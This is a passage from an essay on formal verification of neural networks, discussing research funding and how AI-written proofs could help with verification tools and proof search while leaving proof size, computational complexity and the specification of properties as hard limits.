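Funded work tends towards these narrower applications. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the framework. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA supports work that combines learned components with logical reasoning, and one of its programmes helped fund the research behind the 2026 VNN-COMP report. Collins Aerospace's *Pipelined Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning For Robust Systems* (2026) describes another DARPA project, which assesses whether generative AI agents can help engineers produce proofs about software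 and systems. The paper lists several barriers to wider use of formal methods, including tools that don't scale to real systems, interfaces made for experts, a lack of commercial support, and the skill needed to write properties and understand counterexamples.

### What AI-written proofs change

Untrusted AI systems now write proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and a small program can check those proofs. This makes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal more plausible than it was in 2023, and it weakens Dickson's argument about timing. Cheap expert labour of this kind should help with some obstacles to verification much more than with others.

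The clearest gain from AI agents is in building tools. Vibecheck's second place in 2026 showed how quickly an expert with an agent can produce a competitive verifier. Agents could also write the proof checkers and exact definitions of network operations that the field lacks, and convert old benchmarks to new formats. Most of this work is well understood but tedious, and researchers get little credit for it.

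AI can also take over much of the search for proofs. Today's verifiers mostly split a problem into cases by fixed rules. An AI could look for a symmetry, find a useful fact about two groups of neurons, or choose intermediate conditions that divide a network into parts that can be verified separately.

The size of the proof is a harder limit. A famous mathematical conjecture usually fits into a few lines, but a theorem about a particular trillion-parameter model has to include the parameters, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. The checker has to read all of them unless someone first proves that most don't matter.

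Even if bounding one case took no more computation than running a large model on one token, or about two trillion operations, a processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about four hours to bound the 7.2 million cases that α,β-CROWN once needed for ACAS Xu. Just 23 neurons have more on-off combinations than that, and a large model has millions of neurons. Faster hardware would let a proof cover the combinations of only a few more neurons, so a practical proof would have to avoid checking most of the combinations.

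Cleverness may not always be enough to find a short proof. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete. Most complexity theorists believe that some true instances of coNP-complete problems have no short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If so, some networks have true properties with no such proofs. Trained networks may still have enough structure to permit shorter proofs. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues analysed did, but nobody knows whether a frontier model does.

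AI labour helps least with specifying the property to be verified. The great open problems of mathematics came with statements that experts had agreed on, often decades earlier, but there is no such statement for "does not deceive". An AI system could draft hundreds of candidate formulas, and it could be very useful in finding cases where a formula doesn't match what its author intended. People would still have to decide which formula expresses what they want, and a proof checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong one.

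EASA advises that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. An AI system that finds proofs might therefore not need qualification, because a checker can confirm each proof. An AI system that writes the requirements should be qualified unless people review every requirement, because the checker does not assess the requirements themselves.

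World models are an intermediate case. AI can write simulators, fit them to data and look for situations where their predictions fail. It may also speed up the science the simulators depend on. But the error δ in the earlier formula depends on how the world behaves, so reducing it takes experiments as well as reasoning, and some of them will be slow or dangerous.

The most immediate use of AI-written proofs may be to replace neural networks where a conventional program would also work. Cofer notes that for simple functions, such as choosing a flight level, conventional alternatives exist and engineers use a network to save memory or computing time. An AI system could write a compact conventional program for such a function and prove that it meets the requirements. Vision and language are different. People turned to neural networks for those tasks because they could not write down what a correct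 program should do.
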